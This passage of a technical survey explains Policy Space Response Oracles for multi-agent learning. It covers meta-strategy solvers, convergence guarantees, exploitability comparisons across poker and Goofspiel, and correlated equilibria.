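The matrix adds up both agents' rewards, so it measures how much a pair depends on shared habits, not how much a hostile opponent could gain. That dependence still matters for security because a defender doesn't train with the real attacker, and an overfitted defence could fail against an attacker no more skilful than the one it trained with.

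### The algorithm

Let $\Pi_i$ be the set of all policies available to player $i$, $X_i$ the player's pool, and $\sigma_i$ the meta-strategy over that pool. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Put one policy in each pool, usually one that chooses its actions at random, and estimate the payoffs.
2. For each player $i$, create a new policy $\pi_i'$. At the start of every training episode, draw an opposing policy from $\sigma_{-i}$ and keep it fixed until the episode ends. Update only $\pi_i'$.
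3. Add $\pi_i'$ to $X_i$.
4. Simulate the pairings that are missing from the payoff matrix.
5. Give the matrix to the meta-strategy solver, which returns a new $\sigma$, and go back to step 2.

With two players, the training in step 2 aims for

$$\pi_i'\approx\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_i}\ \sum_{\pi_j\in X_{-i}}\sigma_{-i}(\pi_j)\,u_i(\pi,\pi_j).$$

PSRO differs from double oracle in three ways. Its best responses are approximate and may come from any search or learning method. Its solver may return any mixture over the pool of policies, while double oracle always uses an equilibrium. Its payoff matrix holds averages over simulated games instead of exact payoffs.

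Fixing the opponent, as described earlier, turns the game into a single-agent problem. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, write out the conversion. Let $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$ be the probability that the game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the learner chooses action $a$ and the opponent chooses action $b$. The learner then faces the averaged probabilities

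$$\bar P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\sigma_{-i}(b\mid s).$$

The learner's rewards average in the same way. However, the state must include everything that has happened so far, because the opponent's past actions are clues to which policy the program drew. If $\rho_k(h)$ is the probability that policy $\pi_k$ would have taken all the opponent's actions in the history $h$, the probability that the opponent now takes action $b$ is

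$$\sigma_{-i}(b\mid h)=\frac{\sum_k \sigma_{-i}(\pi_k)\,\rho_k(h)\,\pi_k(b\mid h)}{\sum_k \sigma_{-i}(\pi_k)\,\rho_k(h)}.$$

Suppose an episode lasts seven nights and the attacker's pool holds two equally likely policies, one that hits warehouse A every night and one that hits B every night. A guard without memory can only guess each night and stops 3.5 attacks on average. A guard who remembers where the first attack took place can stop all six later ones, which raises the average to 6.5. Lanctot and colleagues gave their neural networks a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next, so their agents could learn to use earlier observations in this way.

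Estimating the payoffs introduces a separate error. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys how such errors affect equilibria. If every entry in the matrix is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, then at an equilibrium of the estimated matrix neither player can truly gain more than $2\epsilon$ by switching to another policy in the pool, because the alternative may be worth up to $\epsilon$ more than its estimate and the current mixture up to $\epsilon$ less. The bound does not cover policies outside the pool.

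Training is usually the most computationally demanding part of PSRO. In *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021) describe repeated deep reinforcement learning as a heavy burden in complex games, and they and others have looked for ways to reduce the simulation it needs. Even for the small poker games in the 2026 paper by Bighashdel and colleagues, standard PSRO was allotted 10,000 episodes per response, or two million episodes over 100 iterations with two players.

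PSRO can also be applied to games with more than two players and general-sum payoffs. But *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) notes that earlier studies of PSRO focused on two-player zero-sum games, where equilibria are easier to compute.

### Older methods as weights on the pool

Because the solver can return any mixture, PSRO includes several older methods as special cases. Suppose the opponent's pool holds $K$ finished policies and one more is still in training. Lanctot and colleagues describe each method by the weights it gives to these $K+1$ policies.

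| Method | Finished policies, oldest to newest | Policy still in training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reinforcement learning | 0, 0, …, 0 | 1 |
| Iterated best response | 0, …, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Fictitious play | 1/K, 1/K, …, 1/K | 0 |
| Double oracle | equilibrium of the restricted game | 0 |

Iterated best response always trains against the newest policy. When the two players are interchangeable, it is also called self-play. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player responds to how often the opponent has made each choice in the past. As Wellman and colleagues explain, if each policy in the pool counts as one past choice, weighting the policies equally reproduces those frequencies exactly.

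Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the weights matter. Suppose both players start with "rock" and win 1 point for a victory.

| Round | Newest policy only | Equal weights | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock → paper | rock → paper | rock → paper |
| 2 | paper → scissors | ½ rock, ½ paper → paper | paper → scissors |
| 3 | scissors → rock | ⅓ rock, ⅔ paper → paper or scissors | ⅓ each → no improvement |
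| 4 | rock → paper | continues | finished |

Each cell gives the mixture that the player trains against, followed by the best response to it. With all the weight on the newest policy, the loop finds all three moves by the third round but then keeps rediscovering them forever, because the older ones get no weight. The training results look like steady progress, since every new policy beats its training opponent in every game, but each one loses just as easily to the next. The night guard and the attacker cycled between the depot and warehouse A in the same way.

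Fictitious play avoids the trap because old policies keep some weight. Its average play approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, although slowly. This depends on counting each policy as many times as it was added. In the earlier game with one guard, a depot and two warehouses, the equilibrium probabilities were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Fictitious play can approach them only because "guard the depot" enters the pool about three times as often as either of the other policies. If a program deleted duplicates and weighted the remaining policies equally, it would guard each site with probability one third, and the worst-case loss would be 6.67 instead of 4.

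Double oracle finishes in three rounds here, but only after adding every strategy in the game. Lanctot and colleagues objected to both methods. Fictitious play ignores how good the policies in the pool are, so it may keep producing the same response. Double oracle responds to an equilibrium, and that response may fail in situations the equilibrium never reaches. As a compromise, they gave every policy in the pool at least a small probability, using several solvers, including a new one called projected replicator dynamics.

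### Two earlier lines of work

Researchers in co-evolution had already met the problem of cycles. They evolve two or more competing populations, so a trait may lose its value, disappear, and then be needed again. The Nash memory, a remedy from 2003, stores useful strategies and represents them as an equilibrium mixture. It required a symmetric game, in which both sides have the same strategies. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended it to games whose players have different strategies, as attackers and defenders do. According to the survey by Bighashdel and colleagues, this version also allowed oracles that don't return a best response.

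The other line is empirical game-theoretic analysis, which studies a complicated game through a payoff table estimated by simulation. Wellman and colleagues trace the first explicit model of this kind to William Walsh's 2001 doctoral thesis on bidding in supply chains. At first, people wrote the strategies by hand. In 2006, Phelps and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to generate new bidding strategies for a market in which buyers and sellers trade continuously. In 2009, Schvartzman and Wellman studied the same kind of market and used reinforcement learning to train each new strategy against an equilibrium of the current table. The new strategies outperformed hand-written ones.

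That work already used double oracle with a learned response, eight years before PSRO. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge it and present their own work as a continuation, with deep neural networks and more rounds of training. Wellman and colleagues regard the exchangeable meta-strategy solver as the main innovation of the 2017 PSRO paper.

### Training all the levels at once

In the basic loop, each round must finish before the next can start, and a policy trained from scratch must relearn basic skills such as moving and aiming. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a parallel variant, deep cognitive hierarchies. The name refers to a model of human behaviour in which people at each level of reasoning respond to a distribution of people at lower levels.

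The variant fixes the number of levels in advance. With $n$ players and $K$ levels, $nK$ processes run in parallel, and level 0 consists of random policies. Each process trains one policy against a mixture of opponents from its own level and below. It also adjusts its player's mixture using the results of sampled games, and periodically saves the policy and the mixture to a shared disk. The other processes load these copies from time to time, so they train against slightly outdated opponents, which makes the variant an approximation of PSRO.

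The parallel variant also doesn't need a complete payoff matrix. That matrix has $K^n$ entries, while the variant's storage grows as $n^2K^2$. With one attacker and one defender, both grow as $K^2$, so the variant's advantage is speed.

The laser-tag results come from this variant, with ten levels:

| Map | Loss with strangers, independent learners | Loss with strangers, hierarchy | Reward with strangers, independent learners | Reward with strangers, hierarchy |
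|---|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 34.2% | 5.5% | 20.03 | 26.63 |
| small3 | 62.5% | 8.2% | 9.06 | 23.45 |
| small4 | 71.7% | 15.0% | 5.71 | 15.90 |

For the middle map, the paper's average rewards imply losses of 60.7 and 13.1 per cent, so one set of figures must contain a mistake, but the improvement is large either way. On the largest map, the loss was 24.6 per cent with three levels and 15.6 per cent with five, which was nearly as good as with ten.

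These figures are for agents that draw a policy from the final mixture. Using only the top-level policy gave losses of 14.7, 27 and 11.8 per cent, so the mixture was clearly better on the first two maps but slightly worse on the third. The hierarchy also lowered rewards in games where overfitting had not been a problem. Agents playing with their training partners earned about 5 per cent less than independent learners when gathering apples and 17 per cent less when finding their destinations.

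### Poker

The laser tag experiments tested whether policies could play well with players they had not trained with. To measure how close policies were to an equilibrium, Lanctot and colleagues used Leduc poker, which is small enough for a computer to calculate exact best responses. The deck has six cards, two each of jack, queen and king. Each player receives a private card, and the players bet before and after the dealer reveals a shared card.

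The agents trained on a slightly modified version of the game. All three betting actions were always available, and an agent that chose an illegal one received a reward of −14 while the program made a random legal move for it. Because of this penalty, the training reward differed from the utility in the original game, and the training game was no longer zero-sum. To evaluate a policy, the researchers removed its illegal moves and calculated its exploitability in the original game.

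Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO and the parallel variant with neural fictitious self-play, a form of fictitious play that also uses reinforcement learning. Both versions of PSRO reduced NashConv, the sum of the players' regrets, faster at first, but they levelled off and neural fictitious self-play eventually reached a lower value. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this to the level at which each method mixes strategies. Neural fictitious self-play learns an average strategy for each decision in the game, while PSRO mixes complete policies. These runs lasted at most 20 rounds, so the same set of about twenty weights had to determine PSRO's betting probabilities in every situation.

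The ranking was different against fixed opponents, which included a player that acted at random and a strong one produced by 500 iterations of counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard poker algorithm. PSRO and its parallel variant won more against them than neural fictitious self-play did, presumably because they had trained against varied opponents and could recognise weaknesses during a hand. The parallel variant achieved its lowest NashConv when it reserved 40 per cent of the probability for an even spread over the pool, but it won the most against fixed players when it reserved 10 per cent. NashConv matters more to a defender who expects a capable attacker.

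In the 2026 paper, Bighashdel and colleagues compared PSRO with two ordinary multi-agent learning methods in three simulated games with continuous movement, including one in which two pursuers chase a runner. One method trained the agents independently, and the other let them share information during training but not afterwards. PSRO had a lower estimated NashConv than both in all three games, averaged over three random seeds. To estimate NashConv, the researchers trained three new responses for each agent, with twice the usual number of episodes, and kept the best. The true values may be higher, but the researchers tested all the methods in the same way.

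### The guarantee with an imperfect learner

Double oracle is certain to reach an equilibrium because its oracles never miss an improvement. A weaker condition is enough for PSRO. The survey by Bighashdel and colleagues states it for finite games in which the solver returns an equilibrium: as long as the learner always has a non-zero probability of finding a beneficial deviation when one exists, the loop will converge given enough iterations.

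As in the earlier proof, only a new policy can improve on an equilibrium of the restricted game, and a finite game has only finitely many policies. If each training run finds an existing improvement with probability at least $p$, finding one takes at most $1/p$ runs on average, so eventually no improvement remains. The argument requires accurate payoffs. It also does not apply to every solver; iterated best response, for example, cycles even with a perfect oracle.

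The condition also requires the loop to continue after a failure. If a learner finds a particular attack in 5 per cent of its training runs, it will miss that attack 20 times in a row with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent. A loop can satisfy the condition and still not converge in practice if the probability of finding an attack is non-zero but tiny. Suppose an attack works only if the attacker makes 20 correct moves in a row, choosing from five options each time, and earns no reward before the end. Random exploration finds this attack about once in 95 trillion attempts.

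The solution can also get worse along the way, and an example in the survey by Wellman and colleagues shows by how much. Two players choose from the same four strategies, and the table gives one player's payoff.

| Own strategy | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 | Opponent plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

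If both pools start with strategy 1, an exact oracle immediately returns strategy 4, and the loop has found the equilibrium. An imperfect oracle might return 2, which is also better than 1, and then 3. The players would use the newest strategy each time, and each player's regret in the full game would rise from 3 to 4 to 5 before dropping to 0 when strategy 4 enters. Each response would improve the player's result against its training opponent, but the players would become more exploitable until strategy 4 entered, so a run stopped after three rounds would end with its worst solution.

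Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, define the resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, mentioned earlier, precisely. Let $f_i(\sigma_{-i})$ be the policy that player $i$'s learner returns against the mixture $\sigma_{-i}$ when it uses all its available computing power once. The pair of mixtures is such an equilibrium if, for both players,

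$$u_i(\sigma)\ \ge\ u_i\bigl(f_i(\sigma_{-i}),\sigma_{-i}\bigr).$$

This definition requires the inequality to hold only for the policy that the learner returned, not for every possible policy as in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. It therefore depends on the network, the training algorithm and the time available. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that if their loop, a version of the Parallel Nash Memory, stops, it has found a resource-bounded equilibrium. If each learner always comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible payoff, the result is also an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating. But $\epsilon$ is usually unknown for a deep reinforcement learner in a large game, and in the poker tests by Timbers and colleagues, the shortfall varied with the opponent.

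When training involves chance, one failed search for a better response is weak evidence that the learner can't find one, let alone that none exists. In their experiments, Oliehoek and colleagues therefore discarded unsuccessful responses and continued for a set number of iterations. They were training generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces fake data and a classifier tries to distinguish it from real data. They then tested the finished solutions by training new networks of various sizes to exploit them. Even small networks could exploit a conventionally trained generator and classifier, but the mixtures from the loop had almost no measurable exploitability, even against the more complex networks.

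## Choosing the opponent mixture: equilibrium play and its alternatives

Even with exact responses, a solution can get worse during a run if the loop trains against an unhelpful mixture of opponents. Double oracle uses the restricted equilibrium, which is computed only from policies in the pool and often gives many of them zero weight. Schvartzman and Wellman found cases in 2009 where training against this equilibrium was so slow that even adding random strategies could speed it up substantially, as Wang and Wellman recall in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023).

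### How a good response can make the solution worse

In the following zero-sum game, both players choose from the same three strategies. The table gives one player's payoff. The game has the same best responses and regrets as an example in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024).

| Own strategy | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
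|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both pools start with strategy 1. The best response is strategy 2, which gains 1 for either player, so the exploitability (the sum of the players' regrets) is 2. Once both pools contain 1 and 2, strategy 2 earns more than strategy 1 against both strategies, so the restricted equilibrium puts all its weight on 2. But strategy 3, outside the pools, gains 2 for either player against that equilibrium. Adding an exact best response has therefore doubled the exploitability to 4.

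One more round solves this game because it adds strategy 3, which nothing beats. In a large game, the run may end before that happens, and McAleer and colleagues show that the increase can be arbitrarily large.

The pool already contained a much safer mixture, with probability 2/3 on strategy 1 and 1/3 on strategy 2. Against it, neither strategy 2 nor strategy 3 gains more than 2/3, so the regrets sum to only 4/3. Strategy 1 makes the mixture safer because it loses nothing to strategy 3, whereas strategy 2 loses 2, even though strategy 1 looks useless when compared only with the other strategy in the pool.

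### A probability floor and an early stop

Two remedies start from replicator dynamics, a model of natural selection in which a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the current mixture:

$$\frac{d\sigma_i(s)}{dt}=\sigma_i(s)\,\bigl[u_i(s,\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\bigr].$$

A program applies this in small steps of size $\alpha$. After each step, a projection $P$ returns the nearest permitted probability distribution:

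$$\sigma_i\leftarrow P\!\left(\sigma_i+\alpha\,\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt}\right).$$

In projected replicator dynamics, the solver from the original PSRO paper, the smallest permitted probability is $\epsilon$:

$$P_\epsilon(x)=\arg\min_{y}\ \lVert y-x\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s y(s)=1,\ \ y(s)\ge\epsilon\ \text{ for every } s.$$

With a floor of 0.1, the mixture in the example ends at 0.1 on strategy 1 and 0.9 on strategy 2, and the regrets sum to 3.6 instead of 4. Mixing the equilibrium with a uniform distribution over the policies, as one anti-poaching system does, has a similar effect. So does softmax weighting, which gives better policies more weight but every policy some. But a floor also keeps useless policies in the mixture, so the learner spends some of its training on them.

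Wang and Wellman's regularised replicator dynamics has no floor on strategy probabilities. It starts with equal weights and stops as soon as the sum of the regrets within the restricted game falls to a threshold $\lambda$. Because replicator dynamics may never get that close to an equilibrium, the solver also limits the number of steps and returns the best mixture it has found if it reaches that limit.

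If both players put probability $x$ on strategy 1 and the rest on strategy 2, their regrets sum to $2x$ within the pool and, for $x$ up to 2/3, to $4(1-x)$ in the full game. With $\lambda=0.5$, the solver stops at about $x=0.25$, where the sums are about 0.5 within the pool and 3 in the full game. The exact equilibrium, $x=0$, reduces the sum within the pool to 0 but increases the full-game sum to 4.

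Wang and Wellman found the same pattern throughout their runs on two-player Leduc poker, which may explain why stopping early helped. Their solver reached low regret faster than double oracle, fictitious play and projected replicator dynamics. Every threshold they tried led to lower final regret than double oracle, and thresholds in the middle of the range worked best. Stopping after a fixed number of steps worked less well because the right number changes from round to round.

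Another test used a general-sum security game on a network of 100 nodes, where an attacker compromises nodes to reach certain goals and the defender may protect any subset. The full game was taken to be 125 varied policies trained beforehand. Over five random starting points, stopping early led to faster and more consistent convergence than double oracle or fictitious play. The test isolates the choice of mixture but leaves out the difficulty of training new responses.

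A mixture with low full-game regret is not necessarily a good training target. Wang and Wellman got worse results when they trained against the pool mixture with the lowest full-game regret than when they used other targets. They suggest that this mixture may change little between rounds, so the new policies lack variety.

### Anytime double oracle and self-play PSRO

McAleer and colleagues nevertheless chose this target for two-player zero-sum games, because a user can then stop at any time without ending up with a worse solution than before. Their anytime double oracle restricts one player to its pool but lets the opponent use any policy in the full game:

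$$\sigma_i\in\arg\max_{\sigma\in\Delta(X_i)}\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi_{-i}}\ u_i(\sigma,\pi),$$

where $\Delta(X_i)$ is the set of all mixtures over player $i$'s pool. In the example, this gives the mixture of 2/3 and 1/3. Strategies 2 and 3 are then equally good responses, and the algorithm adds the one that is not yet in the pool. Exploitability falls from 2 to 4/3 to 0, whereas with double oracle it goes from 2 to 4 to 0. It can never rise, because a larger pool still contains every mixture that was available before.

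The minimum is taken over the full game, so finding it exactly takes too much computation when the game is large. Anytime PSRO approximates it by alternating between training an opponent for a few steps against the current pool mixture and using a no-regret algorithm to shift weight towards the pool policies that do well against that opponent. If the responses are exact and each restricted problem is solved to within $\epsilon$, exploitability rises by at most $2\epsilon$ from one iteration to the next. The method uses as many simulated episodes as ordinary PSRO.

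Adding one deterministic policy at a time can still be slow. When the equilibrium uses every strategy, as in the digit-guessing game, the pool must contain all of them, although a single randomised policy could replace them. Self-play PSRO therefore trains an extra policy in each iteration against the opponent that is currently exploiting the pool. It then adds two policies to the pool: the usual best response and the average of all versions of the extra policy from training. The extra policy learns from the same episodes as the best response, so it needs more computation but no more simulation.

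In the 2024 experiments on Leduc poker, a tiny Battleship game and four rounds of rock-paper-scissors, self-play PSRO was much less exploitable than PSRO and anytime PSRO from the first iteration. It also did better early on in tests with neural networks, where Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, replaced Leduc poker. However, it tended to level off at a higher exploitability than anytime PSRO, because a changing policy makes it harder to learn the right weights. Anytime PSRO mostly avoided large increases in exploitability, but its results in tiny Battleship varied more than those of ordinary PSRO. McAleer and colleagues suspect this was because anytime PSRO's iterations were too short.

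### Comparing pools fairly

In the three-strategy example, double oracle and its anytime version had the same pool after the first round and differed only in the mixture they drew from it. The survey by Bighashdel and colleagues reports that, as a consequence, the lowest regret a growing pool can achieve never rises, whichever solver chose the training opponents, so a steady decline in it is not evidence that a solver finds better policies.

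Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, show how easy it is to confuse the pool with the mixture when comparing methods. In their example, strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by 0.1 points and strategy 3 by 2, while strategy 3 beats strategy 1 by 3. Double oracle and fictitious play both start with strategy 1. The figures below are sums of regrets in the full game. "Own" means the mixture the method itself uses, and "best" means the least exploitable mixture of the strategies in its pool.

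| Round | Double oracle: pool | Own | Best | Fictitious play: pool | Own | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 4 | 2.45 | 1, 3 | 3 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1, 3 | 2.73 | 2.45 |

When each method is scored by its own mixture, fictitious play seems to be ahead in the second round, although the pools are identical. Its score then improves from 3 to 2.73 without a new strategy, only because it now counts strategy 3 twice. In the "best" columns, the two methods tie, and then double oracle leads clearly.

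A fair comparison therefore applies the same measure to every pool, regardless of which solver guided the training. The best choice is each pool's least exploitable mixture, but finding it takes a lot of computation. It takes less computation to use a single solver to pick a mixture from every pool, preferably the solver that finds the lowest regrets.

The choice of evaluation mixture changed an established result. In Leduc poker, projected replicator dynamics seemed to beat double oracle clearly when each method was evaluated with its own mixture. When Wang and colleagues evaluated both with the restricted equilibrium, they found almost no difference. When they evaluated both with projected replicator dynamics, the two methods performed similarly at first, and projected replicator dynamics did better later, but by less than in the original comparison.

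In games too large for exact regret to be computed, researchers sometimes estimate it by pooling the policies from all their runs and looking for improvements only among those. This estimate can reverse the ranking of methods. In one test, fictitious play had lower estimated regret than its rivals but higher true regret, presumably because none of the runs had found the policies that would exploit it.

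### Global PSRO and the limits of the payoff matrix

Most solvers use only the pool's payoff matrix, and the theorem by Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier applies to all of them. For any such solver, starting strategy and $N$, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ strategies per player in which PSRO, even with exact best responses, either never reaches an equilibrium or needs at least $N-1$ iterations.

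The proof builds the game while the loop is running. The solver's mixture depends only on payoffs already in the matrix, so the builder can see which mixture the solver chooses and then decide the payoffs of the next strategy. That strategy must meet three conditions:

1. It is the best response to the current mixture, so it enters now.
2. It was not a best response to any earlier mixture, so it could not have entered before.
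3. It beats every strategy already in the game.

Suppose strategy 1 beats strategy 0 by 1 point, and the solver puts probability 0.3 on strategy 0 and 0.7 on strategy 1. The builder can set the payoffs so that strategy 2 beats strategy 0 by 0.6 and strategy 1 by 0.9. Strategy 2 then earns 0.81 against the mixture, while strategy 1 earns 0.3. When the pool held only strategy 0, strategy 2 would have earned 0.6, less than strategy 1, so the oracle didn't add it then. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about when linear inequalities have a solution, implies that suitable payoffs exist whenever the builder needs a new strategy. If a strategy already in the pool exploits the mixture strongly enough, the oracle returns that strategy and the iteration adds nothing. The last strategy beats all the others, so it is an equilibrium on its own, but the loop cannot find it until all the others are in the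 pool.

A second theorem shows that the builder can choose the payoffs of such a game so that a different solver finishes within $S+2$ iterations, where $S$ is the number of strategies in the equilibrium. When the equilibrium is a single strategy, three iterations are enough, however large the game. But nobody could use this faster solver in practice, because it needs payoffs from the full game.

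Global PSRO tries to obtain some of that missing information. It judges a pool by its population exploitability, which is the exploitability of its least exploitable mixture:

$$\mathcal{PE}(X)=\min_{\sigma\in\Delta(X)}\ \tfrac12\sum_{i}\rho_i(\sigma).$$

Here $\rho_i$ is player $i$'s regret in the full game, so exploitability is half of NashConv.

Each round has two phases. The first trains responses to $K$ different mixtures, one from an ordinary solver and the rest sampled at random. The experiments used $K=16$, and the ordinary solver's mixture was the restricted equilibrium. A single neural network takes the mixture as an extra input and learns all 16 responses.

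The second phase estimates the population exploitability that would result from adding each candidate separately to the pool. It uses the method from anytime PSRO, again with one shared network for all the candidates. The candidate with the lowest estimated exploitability joins the pool, along with the opponent trained to evaluate it.

The estimates contain errors, and a candidate might get a low score only because its evaluating opponent was badly trained. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a correction:

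$$\text{score}_k=\widehat{\mathcal{PE}}_k+(1-\hat p_k)\,\bigl(\widehat{\mathcal{PE}}(X)-U(\beta_k,\rho^r)\bigr).$$

In this formula, $\hat p_k$ is the new policy's weight in the enlarged pool's mixture, $\beta_k$ is the evaluating opponent, and $\rho^r$ is the old pool's least exploitable mixture. The bracketed term measures how far $\beta_k$ falls short of the old pool's known exploitability. If the mixture hardly uses the new policy, the correction applies almost in full, because adding such a policy should have changed little.

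With exact responses, Global PSRO keeps the convergence guarantee of its ordinary solver. For every matrix-based solver, there are also games that defeat that solver but that Global PSRO is expected to finish within

$$2+\frac{2S}{1-(1-c)^{K-1}}$$

iterations, counting each added policy as one. Here $c$ is a lower bound on the chance that a random mixture reveals a given missing equilibrium strategy. For $S=1$ and $K=16$, the bound is about 4.5 if $c=0.1$ but about 136 if $c=0.001$. Random sampling may therefore help little when only a narrow range of mixtures reveals the important strategy.

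Both phases need simulation. In Leduc poker, each phase gets 800,000 steps, the same budget as one ordinary response. A round adds two policies, so the number of simulator steps per policy is roughly the same as in PSRO. This comparison is based on simulator steps, not computing time.

Zhang and colleagues ran experiments on two small poker games, Liar's Dice, and 5-card and 13-card Goofspiel, in which players bid their cards for prizes. The table gives the estimated population exploitability in the 13-card game, averaged over four runs. AlphaRank is a solver based on an evolutionary model, and NeuPL stores the whole pool in one network.

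| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| PSRO, restricted equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| PSRO, projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |
| PSRO, AlphaRank | 0.459 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL, AlphaRank | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |

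Anytime PSRO did better than PSRO with the restricted equilibrium at first, but their final results were almost the same. Projected replicator dynamics did worst, although it had done well in Leduc poker, so a method's performance in one game doesn't reliably predict its performance in another.

The 13-card figures are imprecise because they depend on trained opponents. Global PSRO's estimate rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps, although the true value cannot rise as the pool grows. Global PSRO's final lead is much larger than this error, and it also had the lowest population exploitability in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. The restricted equilibrium did slightly better in Kuhn poker, a tiny game.

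Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Performance fell most when they trained only the ordinary candidate or chose among the 16 at random, which suggests that the selection matters most. Their work covers only two-player zero-sum games. Population exploitability is harder to compute with more players or general-sum payoffs, and they leave that extension to future work.

### Solvers written by a language model

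Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, automated the search for a better solver using AlphaEvolve, in which a language model (here Gemini 2.5 Pro) repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score well. The search started from equal weights. They scored each version by its exploitability after a PSRO run on four games: three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice.

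The best program, SHOR-PSRO, combines a form of regret matching with a softmax that favours the single best policy. The influence of the softmax shrinks over the first 75 iterations. When Li and colleagues removed regret matching, exploitability on 14 other games rose about 18-fold, averaged on a logarithmic scale over the middle half of the games. Removing the softmax or its schedule lowered exploitability slightly, so the search had probably fitted those parts to its four training games.

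From the useful parts, the researchers built a simpler solver, PM-PSRO. Let $u(s)$ be the payoff of pool policy $s$ against the opponents' current mixture, and let $\bar u$ be the plain average over the pool. The solver repeats

$$R(s)\leftarrow R(s)+u(s)-\bar u,\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{\max(R(s),0)}{\sum_{s'}\max(R(s'),0)},$$

and returns the average of all the mixtures $\sigma$. If no $R(s)$ is positive, it uses equal weights for that step. Policies whose total payoff is below average thus get no weight. The solver takes 1,000 steps for the first policy in the pool and 20 more for each additional one. On the 14 test games, its exploitability was about 13 per cent lower than that of SHOR-PSRO on the same scale.

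The 18 games also included Battleship and Colonel Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields. Each new solver ranked in the top three against the established solvers in every game and came first in 12. Both also beat the established solvers on randomly generated games with three to five players.

All the PSRO experiments used exact best responses and exact payoffs, so they don't test how well the solvers work with an imperfect reinforcement learner. The games had fewer than 350,000 distinct decision situations, and the algorithms came from a single search. The search could also design one solver for training and another for the final mixture, so the lower exploitability may come partly from choosing a better mixture of the strategies in the pool. PM-PSRO uses only the payoff matrix, so the theorem by Zhang and colleagues implies that it also fails on some game.

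### Rewarding policies for being different

Instead of changing the mixture, designers can add a bonus to the learner's objective for policies unlike those in the pool. The survey by Bighashdel and colleagues compares six diversity measures. Five aim to widen the range of payoffs that the pool covers, but this has no established connection to exploitability, since a policy can produce unusual payoffs by losing in a new way.

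The sixth, from *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023), aims to enlarge the policy hull, the set of behaviours that mixtures of the pool can produce. Enlarging the hull cannot raise the defender's population exploitability, because it only gives the defender more mixtures to choose from. During training, the learner receives its usual reward plus a bonus that grows with the difference between its action probabilities and those of policies sampled from the hull. As long as population exploitability is above zero, the policy that maximises this combined objective lies outside the hull, so adding it to the pool enlarges the hull.

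Even this bonus had mixed effects in 13-card Goofspiel. It lowered the final population exploitability from 0.230 to 0.149 with equal weights, but raised it from 0.193 to 0.211 with the restricted equilibrium. When Zhang and colleagues added a diversity bonus to Global PSRO, it helped most in Leduc poker and had small or inconsistent effects elsewhere.

### Several equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and a player can safely use any of them. In general-sum games, the choice of equilibrium matters. Suppose two patrol teams each choose between a northern and a southern site. If they go to the same site, neither gains anything. If they split up, the team at the easier southern site gets 2 and the other gets 1. Each way of splitting up is a Nash equilibrium, but if each team follows the one it prefers, both go south and get nothing. In a third equilibrium,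 each team goes north with probability 1/3 and earns only 2/3 on average. A PSRO loop that follows one of these equilibria may never train the policies needed for the others.

The teams could instead toss a coin to decide who goes north, which gives each of them 1.5 on average. This is a correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of policies from a joint distribution $\mu$ and tells each player only its own part. Nobody gains by disobeying if, for every player $i$, every recommended policy $s_i$ and every alternative $s_i'$,

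$$\sum_{s_{-i}}\mu(s_i,s_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(s_i',s_{-i})-u_i(s_i,s_{-i})\bigr]\le 0.$$

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to follow a recommendation before they hear it. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are both defined by linear constraints, so a solver can find either one much more easily than a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game.

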